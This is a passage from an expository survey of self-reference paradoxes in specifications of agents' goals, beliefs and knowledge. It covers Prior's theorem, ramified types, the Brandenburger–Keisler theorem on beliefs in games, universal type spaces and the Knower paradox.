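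*Paradoxical Desires* (Jerzak 2018) instead proposes changing the logic so that some desires are neither determinately satisfied nor determinately unsatisfied. Giving up excluded middle would not be enough by itself. If N is the agent's only goal, the first step of Prior's proof, which does not use excluded middle, shows that N is not achieved. Then none of the agent's goals is achieved, which is what N states, so N is also achieved.

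### Treating equivalent goals as one

An author can avoid the Russell–Myhill contradiction by treating goals as identical when they are true in the same possible situations. The assumption about E then has simple counterexamples. Let G hold only of the goal that 2 + 2 = 4, and let H hold of no goal. E(G) and E(H) are both true in every situation, so they are the same goal, although G and H differ.

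Counting equivalent goals as one removes none of the other results. The two-proposition table merges as many goals as possible, and Prior's theorem still holds in it. Kaplan's counting argument already assumes that equivalent propositions are identical. Malefa and Bonnie's case depends only on which desires are satisfied. Davis's repair also counted equivalent messages as one, but it worked because it gave up the guarantee of a single message as well.

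The identification also has the drawback of making all mathematical truths one goal, so an agent that wants 117 to equal 117 also wants it to equal 98 + 19. In *A Theory of Structured Propositions*, Bacon (2022) uses these numbers in an example about belief and suggests that the difference may lie in how people represent a proposition, not in the proposition itself. The author of a specification could follow this suggestion by recording the wording of each goal separately.

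Bacon also shows how propositions might have structure without the contradiction. He draws a relation as a box with holes for its arguments. Filling one hole of "loves" with Alice gives the property "Alice loves", and filling the other gives "loves Alice". These are different properties, but filling the remaining hole with Alice gives the same proposition either way. So even apart from the paradox, one cannot always recover a property from a proposition and its subject. The rules for building complex properties also never put one argument in two holes, which is another ban on copying. This excludes the property D, whose definition uses p twice, but it also excludes many other properties that Church's λ would define. Part of the case for the theory's consistency is still conjecture.

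### Goals an agent cannot have

Prior accepted his theorem and concluded that some attitudes are impossible. On his view, the sentence on the whiteboard seems to express something but does not, and an operator who types "none of this agent's goals is achieved" into an empty settings field gives the agent no goal. Other philosophers hold that the whiteboard sentence expresses something else, or several things at once, but they do not clearly explain what.

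Bacon and colleagues object that W can also mean "it *seems* that the agent has the goal". On this reading, the theorem implies that it cannot even seem to someone looking at the settings that N is the agent's only goal, which is hard to believe.

They also describe a case in which Kaplan declares that everything the Pope says is false. This is an ordinary remark unless Kaplan is the Pope. Similarly, an agent's only goal may be that no goal of the agent in room 101 is achieved. Whether this is possible depends on who is in the room, so an author cannot determine which goals to forbid by checking their wording.

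For a specification, Prior's answer is still the easiest to adopt. It keeps the logic, lets the operator type anything, and drops the axiom that whatever she types becomes the agent's only goal. After examining the alternatives, Bacon and colleagues are also inclined to accept the theorem at face value. They find this uncomfortable and suspect that what we call "thinking" may be a family of relations.

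### Quantifiers that miss some goals

Prior's proof puts N for p in N. *Free logic* blocks this by restricting universal instantiation, so that a meaningful sentence may express something outside the range of "every proposition". One of Bacon and colleagues' models has three possible situations. The quantifier ∀p ranges over only two propositions, one true in every situation and the other in none:

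| Situation | The agent's only goal | Within the range of ∀p? | Truth value of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | the proposition true in every situation | yes | false |
| y | the proposition true in no situation | yes | true |
| z | the proposition true in y and z only | no | true |

N is true in exactly y and z, so it is the agent's only goal in z, and there is no contradiction. The result is still strange, because in z the agent has the goal N and N is true, but "none of the agent's goals is achieved" is also true, since its quantifier does not range over N.

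This would be a serious defect in a specification, because one could no longer infer from "every goal the agent holds has passed review" that N has passed review if the agent holds it. Writing a separate sentence for each instance would not replace a single general statement that can appear inside other statements, as in "it is possible that the agent holds every goal".

Some assumptions about as natural as the original one also remain inconsistent in free logic. Suppose that an agent has at least one goal within the range of ∀p, and that all such goals have the same truth value as N. If one of them is achieved, N is false, so that goal must be false too. If none is achieved, N is true, so they must all be true. Both cases are contradictory, and the argument never substitutes N for p. Bacon and colleagues therefore see little gain in weakening the quantifier rules to avoid these paradoxes.

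### Ranking goals by what they quantify over

Russell's ramified types give a reason for leaving N out of its own range. Goals of level 0 do not quantify over goals. A goal that quantifies over goals of level 0 has level 1, one that quantifies over goals of level 1 has level 2, and so on. The nearest thing to N is N₀, "none of the agent's goals *of level 0* is achieved", which has level 1. If N₀ is the agent's only goal, the agent has no goals of level 0, so N₀ is true and the agent achieves it. No contradiction follows, because N₀ is not in its own range.

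Ramification blocks the Russell–Myhill argument too. If G applies to goals of level 0, then E(G) quantifies over such goals and has level 1. So G does not apply to E(G), and D is ill-typed.

Quantifiers for different levels can't all obey universal instantiation without restriction. Suppose ∀ and Π both do. Then ∀p φ(p) implies φ(q) for any proposition q, and hence Πq φ(q), and the converse follows in the same way. The two quantifiers would be equivalent, and the levels would be pointless. So ramification is itself a kind of free logic, and the combination of goals just described remains impossible for N₀ and goals of level 0.

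The main drawback is that no agent can have a goal about all its goals at once. The instruction "Give up any of your goals on request" covers only goals below some level and is itself above them, so it does not cover itself. An author can add a similar instruction for each higher level, but no single goal implies them all.

One can ramify less by ranking only attitudes or only quantifiers. Bacon and colleagues consider ranking only attitudes, so that an agent has₂ the goal that everything it has₁ as a goal should fail. N remains well formed, but the ranking rules out W(N), in which W occurs within its own scope. However, Kaplan's axiom is still well typed at each level and still contradictory if propositions are sets of worlds. If one ranks only quantifiers, there are models in which the agent can have any single goal, including every version of N. Bacon and colleagues find no immediate benefit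 in ranking both.

A related option is *predicative* comprehension, which bars the definition of a property from quantifying over properties of the same type or higher. This rules out D, which quantifies over all properties of goals. According to Fritz and colleagues, Walsh proves in *Predicativity, the Russell-Myhill Paradox, and Church's Intensional Logic* (2015) that structured propositions are consistent under this restriction. But the restriction also rules out Napoleon's property of having all the properties that great generals have.

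### What reducibility gives back

Ramified types also interfere with ordinary mathematics. One can treat a real number as the set of fractions smaller than it. The least upper bound of a collection of real numbers then contains every fraction that belongs to *some number in the collection*. This definition quantifies over real numbers, so the bound has a higher level than the numbers it bounds. *Extensionalism without Logicism* (2026), a paper on Russell's logic and its critic Alice Ambrose, gives the least upper bound theorem as an example of a theorem whose proof has to treat a predicate of a higher type as if it were of a lower one.

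Russell therefore added the *axiom of reducibility* in 1908. Under this axiom, every property, whatever its level, holds of exactly the same things as some property of the lowest level its arguments allow. This restores the least upper bounds. Suppose an author defines "conflicts with another of the agent's goals" for goals of level 0. The definition quantifies over goals, but the axiom supplies a property of the lowest level that holds of the same goals.

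The axiom does not bring back the paradoxes above. It lowers the level of a property but does not make that property apply to higher-level goals, so G still does not apply to E(G). It also does not give an agent a goal about all its goals.

Ramsey dropped the levels because the axiom of reducibility left them with no effect in mathematics. He also argued that the paradoxes they had blocked belonged to the study of language, not to logic. But N contains no word for truth or meaning. Dustin Tucker and Richmond Thomason argue in *Paradoxes of Intensionality* (2011) that paradoxes about attitudes are neither set-theoretical nor semantical, so Ramsey's reason for simplifying the theory does not apply to them.

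Levels protect a specification only if no axiom connects a low-level goal with quantification over goals. Suppose a specification takes "well off" as a basic term and has an axiom that an agent with a single goal of level 0 is well off if and only if that goal is achieved. The goal "the agent is badly off" contains no quantifier, so it has level 0 and the axiom applies to it. An agent with only this goal is then well off if and only if it is badly off, and the contradiction returns in the ramified theory. If "well off" were instead defined by quantifying over goals of level 0, the goal would have level 1 and the axiom would not apply to it.

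Bacon and colleagues generalize this problem. Suppose that basic physical facts settle which goals every agent has and whether they are achieved. Then some proposition about those facts alone is true in exactly the situations where N₀ is true. It has level 0, yet it can't be the agent's only goal, for the same reason that N could not. The physical facts could settle all this even if no sentence expressed the proposition, so an author might never be able to write the goal down. An axiom that an agent can have any single goal of level 0 would still be false.

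## Agents that model one another

The goals in the previous section caused trouble because they could be about goals. Beliefs can also be about beliefs, and in game theory they nearly always are. A card player deciding whether to bluff considers what her opponent believes about her hand, and what he believes she believes about his. A specification of such players has to state which beliefs they can have. Allowing all of them seems safest, because leaving a belief out assumes that nobody will ever hold it. Brandenburger and Keisler proved in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006) that no specification can allow all beliefs, for one natural meaning of "all", even if each player has beliefs only about the other.

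Game theorists care about this because some of their results require a model that contains every belief of the relevant kind. They try to derive how people will play from assumptions about rationality, such as that Ann is rational, that she believes Bob is rational, and so on. Brandenburger and Keisler cite two derivations with this requirement, both of which lead to backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first.

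### Believing and assuming

A belief model has two sorts of individuals, states for Ann and states for Bob. Each state determines what that player thinks about the other. P(x,y) means that Ann, in state x, considers Bob's state y possible. Q(y,x) means that Bob, in state y, considers Ann's state x possible. In every state, a player considers at least one of the other's states possible, and each player has at least one state in which he or she rules out at least one of the other's states.

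Let Y be a set of Bob's states. In state x,

- Ann *believes* Y if every state she considers possible is in Y;
- Ann *assumes* Y if the states she considers possible are exactly those in Y.

An assumption is thus a player's strongest belief, from which all the others follow. Here is a small model:

| State | States of the other player considered possible |
|---|---|
| a₁ (Ann) | b₂ |
| a₂ (Ann) | b₁, b₂, b₃ |
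| b₁ (Bob) | a₁ |
| b₂ (Bob) | a₂ |
| b₃ (Bob) | a₁, a₂ |

In a₁, Ann assumes that Bob is in b₂. She also believes that he is in b₁ or b₂, but she doesn't assume it. In b₂, Bob is certain that Ann is in a₂, so Ann in a₁ is certain that he is wrong about her.

### The paradox

Brandenburger and Keisler first state their paradox informally. It concerns a belief that Ann cannot have, namely that what Bob assumes about her is that she considers this very assumption of his wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then what he assumes is true in her view, so she doesn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't, then what he assumes is false in her view, so she does believe it is wrong.

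This version is loose about truth and about what Ann knows of her own beliefs. The formal version needs neither. It replaces "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" with a condition D on Ann's states:

D(x): ∀y (P(x,y) → ¬Q(y,x)).

D holds of a state x of Ann's if Bob rules x out in every state of his that Ann considers possible in x. In the table, D holds of a₁ but not of a₂, because in a₂ Ann considers b₂ possible, and in b₂ Bob considers a₂ possible.

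Now suppose that in some state x₀ Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

1. If D holds of x₀, take any state y₀ that Ann considers possible in x₀. By D, Bob rules x₀ out in y₀. But Bob assumes D in y₀, so he considers *every* state with D possible, including x₀. This is a contradiction.
2. If D does not hold of x₀, Ann considers some y₀ possible in which Bob considers x₀ possible. Bob assumes D in y₀, so he considers *only* states with D possible. Then D holds of x₀, which is again a contradiction.

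So Ann has no such state. The argument in the first case would fail if Bob merely believed D, because he could then rule out some of the states where D holds.

The table shows what happens when we try to add the missing belief. Bob assumes D only in b₁, and Ann has no state in which she is certain of b₁. Suppose we add one, a₃. Bob in b₁ considers only a₁ possible, so he rules out a₃, and D now holds of a₃ as well as a₁. He then no longer assumes D in b₁. If we add a state b₄ in which he considers exactly a₁ and a₃ possible, he assumes D there, but Ann has no state in which she is certain of b₄.

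### No model has every belief

The table is a consistent model so far. Deriving a contradiction requires an existence axiom. Brandenburger and Keisler call a belief model *complete* for a language if, for every condition expressible in the language that holds of at least one of one player's states, the other player has a state in which he or she assumes that condition. They prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language, which has P, Q, the usual connectives and quantifiers over both sorts of states.

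Suppose D holds of some state. By completeness, Bob has a state in which he assumes D. The condition "Bob assumes D" therefore holds of some state, so by completeness Ann has a state in which she assumes it, and therefore believes it. But we have just seen that she has no such state.

It remains to show that D holds somewhere. Let N be the condition that Bob rules nothing out. Completeness gives Ann a state x₁ in which she rules nothing out, because she can assume what is trivially true. By applying completeness several more times, we get a state x₂ in which Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes N. Suppose D fails for x₂. Then Ann considers some y₂ possible in which Bob considers x₂ possible, and we can reason as follows:

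1. In y₂, Bob believes that Ann believes N. He considers x₂ possible, so Ann does believe N in x₂.
2. In x₂, Ann considers y₂ possible, so N holds of y₂. Bob rules nothing out there.
3. But in y₂ he believes that Ann believes N. Since he rules nothing out, she must believe N in all her states, including x₁.
4. In x₁ she rules nothing out either, so N holds of all Bob's states. He then never rules anything out, which the definition of a belief model forbids.

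So D holds of x₂. The proof uses only six conditions, so every belief model lacks a belief in at least one of them: the trivial truth, N, "Ann believes N", "Bob believes that Ann believes N", D, or "Bob assumes D".

The sorts do not prevent this. P always takes one of Ann's states first and one of Bob's second, Q takes them in the reverse order, and no formula in the proof relates a state to itself. The model need not include any beliefs Ann has about herself.

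Brandenburger had published a simpler result in 2003, which concerns all sets of states and not just those a language can define. Suppose Bob has 3 states. They form 2³ − 1 = 7 nonempty sets, and Ann assumes only one set in each of her states, so she needs at least 7 states to assume them all. Those 7 states form 2⁷ − 1 = 127 nonempty sets, so Bob needs at least 127 states, and so on without end. For infinite models, the same conclusion follows from Cantor's theorem. One player, say Ann, has no more states than the other. Bob's states form more nonempty sets than he has states, so Ann has too few states to assume them all.

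Players may be unable to think about arbitrary sets, but the 2006 theorem shows that restricting them to conditions expressible in first-order logic does not remove the problem. Counting alone would allow an infinite model to be complete for a language with a finite vocabulary, since such a language has no more conditions than there are natural numbers. The restriction does work if the language leaves out P and Q. This can be shown by numbering the conditions, the same method that showed the helper platform was consistent when its axiom covered only conditions that don't mention assisting.

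Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that if players may use the same logic as the theorist who describes them, there are statements they can think about but cannot assume.

### Longer circles of agents

Although no agent has beliefs about itself, Abramsky and Zvesper find self-application by joining the two relations. Let R(x,x′) mean that Ann, in x, considers some state possible in which Bob considers x′ possible. Both x and x′ are Ann's states, so R can relate a state to itself, and D(x) is ¬R(x,x). If Ann, in x, believes that Bob assumes some condition p, then R relates x to exactly the states where p holds. In the terms of Lawvere's theorem, x represents p. If every condition had such a state, negation would have a fixed point.

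The same reduction works for any number of agents. In the three-agent case, Ann has beliefs only about Bob, Bob only about Carol, and Carol only about Ann. The impossible state is one in which Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes that Ann is in a state from which no chain of possibilities leads through Bob and Carol back to that state.

Abramsky and Zvesper also explain why only the last agent in the chain has to assume something. Suppose Carol can assume any condition in a given collection, and Bob can believe any condition of the form "Carol assumes p". Composing their relations then gives a relation that can assume anything Carol can. Adding further agents preserves this ability if each can believe the relevant conditions. Abramsky and Zvesper prove a converse too, that a relation preserves the ability in every such case only if it supplies all those beliefs.

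Giving each agent a separate sort therefore does not prevent the contradiction, and neither does banning beliefs about oneself. Any cycle of agents modeling one another can produce it if the guarantees around the cycle are strong enough, so one has to check who models whom across the whole specification.

### Giving up part of completeness

Breaking the circle avoids the paradox. Suppose we require only that Ann can assume every nonempty set of Bob's states. Then, whatever Bob's states are and whatever he believes about Ann, we can give Ann one state for each such set, or seven if Bob has three states. This would suit a specification of an auditor and a clerk in which only the auditor needs a full range of beliefs.

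One can also require only that each player be able to believe, rather than assume, any nonempty set of the other's states. Two states for each player are then enough. Let Ann be certain of b₁ in a₁ and of b₂ in a₂, and let Bob be certain of a₁ in b₁ and of a₂ in b₂. Any nonempty set of Bob's states contains b₁ or b₂, and Ann believes the set in the matching state. As Brandenburger and Keisler note, the paradox therefore doesn't arise in ordinary logics of belief, which can't express "assumes". The model represents uncertain players poorly, though, because Ann believes "b₁ or b₂" only by being certain of one of them. The theorem still holds for a language that keeps "assumes" and drops "believes".

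The third option keeps both players and both notions but removes negation from the language. A *positive* formula may use "and", "or", the quantifiers, "believes" and "assumes". For any finite or countable sets of strategies, Brandenburger and Keisler construct a model that is complete for its positive formulas. Each state in this model consists of a strategy and a *type*, which determines the player's beliefs. The states form a space with a notion of distance, and a set of states is closed if it contains every state that its members come arbitrarily close to. Ann's types are the infinite sequences of zeros and ones. A continuous function maps these sequences to the nonempty closed sets of Bob's states, and every such set corresponds to at least one sequence. Bob's types work the same way, so each player can assume any nonempty closed set of the other's states.

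This is enough because every positive formula defines a closed set. The argument does not extend to formulas with negation, since the complement of a closed set need not be closed. The negation of D is positive. It holds when Ann considers some state possible in which Bob considers her actual state possible. But D itself cannot be equivalent to any positive formula in such a model, because the contradiction would then return.

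Abramsky and Zvesper build similar models in stages. They start with a single type for each player, then repeatedly form new types from the permitted sets of the other player's states, until another step adds nothing. This takes one infinite sequence of stages with a suitable space of closed sets, or two, one after the other, if players may assume only finite sets.

It isn't clear how useful the positive language is for game theory. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether any logic both has complete models for every game and can express rationality well enough to derive the usual predictions.

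### Beliefs built level by level

Economists usually describe beliefs by probabilities, and a stratified construction works for beliefs described this way. The idea comes from John Harsanyi's work on games in which players lack information about one another.

- At level 1, Ann has a probability for heads, say 70%.
- At level 2, she has probabilities for combinations of the coin and Bob's level-1 belief. She may give 70% to "heads, and Bob is certain of heads" and 30% to "tails, and Bob thinks it is fifty-fifty".
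- At level 3, she has probabilities for combinations of the coin and Bob's beliefs at levels 1 and 2, and so on.

The levels must be coherent, so a higher level must agree with the lower ones on whatever they both cover. In the example, the total probability of heads is 70% at both levels. Beliefs at each level are only about the coin and lower levels, so no belief is about itself.

Ann's type is the whole infinite sequence. Bob has a whole sequence too, and Ann may have beliefs about all of it at once, for instance about whether Bob is certain of heads, certain that she is certain of heads, and so on forever. Mertens and Zamir (1985) showed in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information* that these beliefs don't require another level on top of all the finite ones. The probability of an event that involves all of Bob's levels is the limit of the probabilities of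 events that involve only finitely many, so Ann's sequence already determines it. Each type therefore amounts to a single probability distribution over the coin and the other player's types, and every such distribution belongs to some type.

The result is a *universal* type space, meaning that any other type space maps into it in exactly one way that preserves the facts and the beliefs. Mertens and Zamir also showed that games with finitely many states can approximate games of this kind.

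Cantor's theorem does not rule out such a space, because the space must contain a type for each probability distribution, not for each set of types. In the example, each player has as many types as there are real numbers, and there are no more distributions over these types than there are types.

The original proof relies on topological assumptions to turn a coherent sequence into a probability distribution. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, proved that a universal space exists even without those assumptions. In that case, some coherent sequences do not correspond to any distribution, so Heifetz and Samet built their space only from the sequences that occur in some type space, rather than from all coherent sequences.

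### Why the levels of knowledge never end

The same approach fails for knowledge. In a *knowledge space*, as in Davis's theory, a player knows whatever holds in every state the player can't rule out. Heifetz and Samet (1998) proved in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* that no universal knowledge space exists if there are at least two players and two possible facts, such as heads and tails.

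The *rank* of a knowledge space is the number of levels after which further statements about who knows what add no new distinctions. A map that preserves knowledge can't go from one space to another of lower rank. Spaces of every rank can be constructed, including infinite ranks, so no single space can receive such maps from all the others.

Their construction describes two players who drink too much. A player who is sober at stage 0 knows how the coin landed, and one who is drunk does not. A player who is sober at a later finite stage knows whether the other was sober at the stage before. Each player knows his own record, and each is eventually drunk at all the remaining finite stages.

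Stage ω comes after all the finite stages. A player who is sober there knows whether the other player's final run of drunkenness before ω began at an even or odd stage. He could not have learned this at any finite stage, because he was drunk himself from some stage on and so could never rule out that the other had stayed sober longer. The finite levels therefore do not determine what he knows at level ω. At level ω + 1, players can have knowledge about level ω, and the construction continues through all the infinite ordinals.

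Probability avoids this because it is continuous. Ann's probabilities for "the number is below n", for every n, determine her probability that there is such a number. But she can know that there is such a number without knowing any upper bound on it. Heifetz and Samet attribute the whole difference between the two cases to continuity.

*Hierarchies of knowledge: an unbounded stairway* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) constructs a standard knowledge space for each finite or infinite level. Someone specifying what agents know can therefore choose a level, much as one chooses a universe in Lean, but every choice leaves out some possible states of knowledge.

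Roy and Pacuit suggest requiring a universal structure to account only for what a language with finite sentences can express. Universal structures for knowledge do exist under this weaker requirement. However, in *How canonical is the canonical model?*, Heifetz examined a model by Robert Aumann whose states are complete, consistent lists of such sentences. He found that the sentences do not determine which states a player can tell apart, and that there are as many ways to specify this as there are sets of real numbers.

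### An impossibility with a different source

Brandenburger, Amanda Friedenberg and Keisler published another impossibility theorem in 2008, about players who avoid *weakly dominated* strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. To see why such a strategy is bad, a player must treat all the opponent's moves as possible, but she also expects the opponent to avoid weakly dominated strategies himself. Many readers blamed the theorem on having too many beliefs, though not every negative result in this area has that cause.

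The 2008 paper reconciled the two by giving each player a ranked list of probability distributions, in which the later ones only break ties. To "assume" something then means, roughly, to consider it infinitely more likely than its opposite. The theorem states that in a complete model where beliefs vary continuously with the types that hold them, the players cannot both be rational, assume each other's rationality, assume that the other assumes it, and so on, unless neither player cares about the outcome of the game. Readers inferred that such a model contains too many types, so that the players know too little about each other.

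Keisler and Lee (2023) cast doubt on this explanation in *Common Assumption of Rationality*. For every finite game, they construct a complete model in which all these assumptions hold at once, and the players then choose exactly the strategies that survive repeated removal of weakly dominated ones. They also show that one can make any such model continuous, so that the theorem applies, without changing any type's beliefs. The only change is in which sets of types count as *open*. A player who assumes an event must give some weight to every part of it that an open set picks out, so more open sets require more caution. Two models can therefore contain the same hierarchies of beliefs even though the players can assume each other's rationality at every level in only one of them.

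Completeness in this sense is consistent because it requires a type only for every permitted ranked list, not for every definable condition. But Keisler and Lee's model depends on the game, and they do not know whether one model could work for all games with the same strategies.

### Beliefs that only look ahead

All the contradictions among players so far depend on circular beliefs. Karimi (2016), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, offers a counterexample to the idea that we could avoid contradictions by forbidding such circles, so that no belief refers to itself even through other agents. The example is modeled on Yablo's infinite sequence of sentences and has infinitely many pairs of players, A₁ and B₁, A₂ and B₂, and so on. Each Aᵢ believes that Bᵢ assumes the following: for every later pair Aⱼ and Bⱼ, Aⱼ believes that Bⱼ's assumption is wrong. Each Bᵢ's assumption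 concerns only later pairs, so the beliefs never form a circle.

Karimi then replaces the pairs with Ann and Bob at successive moments. At every moment, Ann believes that Bob assumes that from the next moment on she will always believe his assumption to be wrong. Say that Ann is *dismissive* at a moment if condition D holds of her state then. By the same reasoning as before, she is dismissive at a moment if and only if her state is *not* one that will be dismissive at all later moments. In other words:

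*Ann is dismissive now if and only if there is a later moment at which she is not.*

Suppose she is not dismissive at some moment. Then she is dismissive at every later moment, including the next one. But she can be dismissive at that next moment only if there is a still later moment at which she is not, which is a contradiction. So she is dismissive at every moment. But then, by the same equivalence, there must be a later moment at which she is not, which is also a contradiction.

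Karimi's proof of this result uses an earlier theorem without proving one of its conditions, that Ann has a state in which she always considers everything possible. The argument just given doesn't need that condition, so the result still holds.

Philosophers dispute whether Yablo's paradox is free of circularity, and the same doubt applies here because a single sentence with "at every moment" describes all of Ann's beliefs, using the same condition D each time. But even if that description hides some circularity, no individual belief leads back to itself, so a checker that followed each belief to the beliefs it refers to would find no loop.

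A hierarchy with a lowest level excludes the sequence. If each belief could refer only to beliefs with a smaller number, the numbers would have to decrease forever along the sequence, which is impossible if they start at zero. The hierarchy of Mertens and Zamir has a lowest level because it starts from the coin. A last moment would also remove the contradiction. Ann would not be dismissive at the last moment, since nothing comes later, and she would be dismissive at every moment before it.

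## Levels of truth and knowledge among agents that talk about each other

A hierarchy with a lowest level keeps beliefs consistent as long as somebody assigns the levels. A game theorist can assign them from outside, but agents that talk about each other usually can't. For example, Bob may say that Alice is wrong about most things without checking whether any of her statements were about him. Critics of levels argue that a specification with levels has to misrepresent such remarks or leave them out. The dispute over levels begins with the choice of how to formalize "knows".

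### Operators and predicates

"Alice knows that the door is locked" has two common translations. One puts an *operator* in front of a formula, like a negation sign, as in [Alice] locked. The other applies a *predicate* to the name of a sentence, as in Knows(Alice, ⌜locked⌝), where the corner quotes turn a sentence into its name. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, describes the difference as grammatical. An operator makes a sentence out of a sentence, while a predicate makes a sentence out of a term, which is an expression that names something.

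In ordinary modal logic, the logic of such operators, an operator attaches only to formulas and never to a variable, so there is no way to write "Alice knows everything Bob knows". With a predicate it is easy:

∀x (Knows(Bob, x) → Knows(Alice, x)).

Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, uses a belief of this kind to explain why AI researchers found predicates attractive. Predicates let agents refer to all their own beliefs, or to all of somebody else's, which matters when agents reason about their own and others' reasoning. Konolige (1980), in *A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multiagent Planning System*, gives another reason. The usual semantics for operators makes every agent know all the consequences of what it knows, which no real agent has the resources to do. If beliefs are sentences, a specification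 can describe which inferences an agent actually makes.

### The Knower

If knowledge applies to sentences, a sentence can be about whether someone knows that same sentence. For example, message 7 on a noticeboard might read "Alice does not know message 7". Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, finds nothing wrong with using a sentence's name inside the sentence itself. We can give the name "Jack" to any string of words, including "Jack is short", which then becomes meaningful and true.

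Banning such names would not help a specification that includes elementary arithmetic. We can number all its formulas and treat statements about sentences as statements about numbers. Write K(x) for "Alice knows the sentence with number x". If n is the number of a formula with one variable, let s(n) be the number of the sentence we get by putting n itself in place of the variable. The formula ¬K(s(x)) has some number m. Putting m for x gives the sentence ¬K(s(m)), and by the definition of s the number of this sentence is s(m). Call the sentence κ. It states that Alice does not know κ, and arithmetic proves

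κ ↔ ¬K⌜κ⌝.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind, the Knower, in 1960. Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes it as a purified form of the surprise examination, a variant of the unexpected hanging. Montague extended the result to necessity in 1963, and in 1980 Richmond Thomason proved a version for belief, where K(x) means that Alice believes x. Their assumptions, in Bolander's formulation, apply to all sentences φ and ψ:

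| | Assumption | Montague (knowledge) | Thomason (belief) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | K⌜φ⌝ → φ | yes | no |
| A2 | K⌜K⌜φ⌝ → φ⌝ | yes | yes |
| A3 | K⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (K⌜φ⌝ → K⌜ψ⌝) | yes | yes |
| A4 | K⌜φ⌝, if arithmetic proves φ | yes | yes |
| A5 | K⌜φ⌝ → K⌜K⌜φ⌝⌝ | no | yes |
| A6 | ¬K⌜φ ∧ ¬φ⌝ | no | yes |

For knowledge, A1 means that whatever Alice knows is true, and A2 that she knows this about each sentence. By A3 and A4 she knows what follows from her knowledge and what arithmetic proves. A contradiction follows in four steps:

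1. By A1, if Alice knew κ, it would be true, and then she would not know it. So she does not know κ. This is what κ states, so κ is true.
2. Apart from A1, step 1 used only logic and arithmetic, which therefore prove (K⌜κ⌝ → κ) → κ. By A4, Alice knows this too.
3. By A2, she knows K⌜κ⌝ → κ. By A3, she then knows κ.
4. This contradicts step 1.

*A Paradox Remains* (Petzolt 2008) states Montague's theorem with fewer conditions: arithmetic, A1, and a rule that lets us infer K⌜φ⌝ whenever we have proved φ. Step 1 proves κ, so the rule gives K⌜κ⌝.

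Thomason's version doesn't require Alice's beliefs to be true. Steps 2 and 3 don't use A1, so she still believes κ. By A5, she believes that she believes κ. She also believes that she doesn't believe κ, because κ implies this. She therefore believes a contradiction, which A6 forbids. Dropping A6 makes the assumptions consistent, but Alice then believes every sentence, since every sentence follows from a contradiction.

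According to *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar*, these results generalize Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences. Montague's assumptions don't require Alice to be omniscient. She might know some arithmetic, trust her own knowledge, draw conclusions, and be ignorant of everything else. Grim nevertheless takes the Knower to count against any notion of omniscience.

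### One predicate for each level

Tarski avoided the paradoxes of truth with a series of languages. The first, L₀, has no word for truth. L₁ adds a predicate "true₁" for the sentences of L₀, L₂ adds "true₂" for the sentences of L₁, and so on. An author can number knowledge predicates in the same way, so that K₁ applies to sentences that do not mention knowledge and K₂ to those that mention at most K₁.

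Arithmetic still lets us construct a sentence κ₁ that is equivalent to ¬K₁⌜κ₁⌝. But κ₁ contains K₁, so it is not a sentence of L₀, and the assumptions about K₁ do not apply to it. If K₁ holds only of sentences of L₀, then Alice does not know₁ κ₁. κ₁ is therefore true, and she can know₂ it without contradiction. Kripke points out that Tarski never banned self-reference. The levels follow from theorems about what a classical language can define.

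The sentence that made the knowledge predicate attractive, "Alice knows everything Bob knows", now becomes a series of sentences: Alice knows₁ everything Bob knows₁, Alice knows₂ everything Bob knows₂, and so on. As with ranked goals, no single sentence covers every level.

Konolige built levels into a formalism for a computer agent that plans with other agents. Each agent's beliefs are sentences of an *object language*, and a *metalanguage* describes them. For example, if agent A₀ believes that block B is on block C and that a block with something on it isn't clear, A₀ can derive that C isn't clear. In the metalanguage, an agent *believes* a sentence if it can be proved from the agent's basic beliefs, and *knows* the sentence if it is also true. The metalanguage can also describe partial information, such as that A₀ either believes C to be clear or believes it not to be. This is more than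 the belief that C is either clear or not, which every agent has.

The Knower paradox does not arise, since "knows" belongs to the metalanguage and applies to sentences of the object language. But A₀ also needs beliefs about what Bob believes. For that, the object language must have its own belief predicates and serve as the metalanguage for a third language. The original metalanguage then needs names for the object language's names for sentences of the third language. Konolige admits that this quickly becomes confusing as the depth increases, and hopes that real problems will need little depth. His main example, the wise men puzzle, already needs three languages. In it, each man tries to work out the color of the spot on his own forehead from what the others say they don't know, so one of them has to consider what a second can conclude about a third.

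Konolige also describes planning as self-reflection, because an agent has to work out what it will believe at each stage of its plan. One of his rules lets the agent infer that it believes whatever it takes to be true. The beliefs it ascribes to itself with this rule are sentences of the object language, one level below the language it uses to ascribe them.

### Two agents whose remarks have no levels

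In Konolige's system the author decides in advance who reasons about whom, and how deeply, whereas Kripke's objection concerns speakers who have not settled this beforehand.

Suppose Alice and Bob each file three reports, two of them about deliveries. Alice's third report is "Most of Bob's reports are false", and Bob's is "Most of Alice's reports are false". For each remark to cover all of the other agent's reports, it must have a higher level than the other remark, and no assignment of levels allows this for both. If both remarks have level 1, each covers only the other agent's delivery reports, which is not what either agent meant.

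Yet we can often work out whether the remarks are true:

| Alice's delivery reports | Bob's delivery reports | Alice's remark | Bob's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| both true | both false | true | false |
| one true, one false | both false | true | false |
| both false | both false | true | true |
| one true, one false | one true, one false | true if Bob's is false | true if Alice's is false |

In the first three rows, Bob's deliveries alone make Alice's remark true, and we can then assess Bob's remark. In the last row, exactly one of the remarks is true, but the facts don't determine which. In Kripke's own example, John Dean and Richard Nixon each declare that everything the other says about Watergate is false. If Dean has said something else about Watergate that is true, then Nixon's declaration is false, whether or not Dean's is true.

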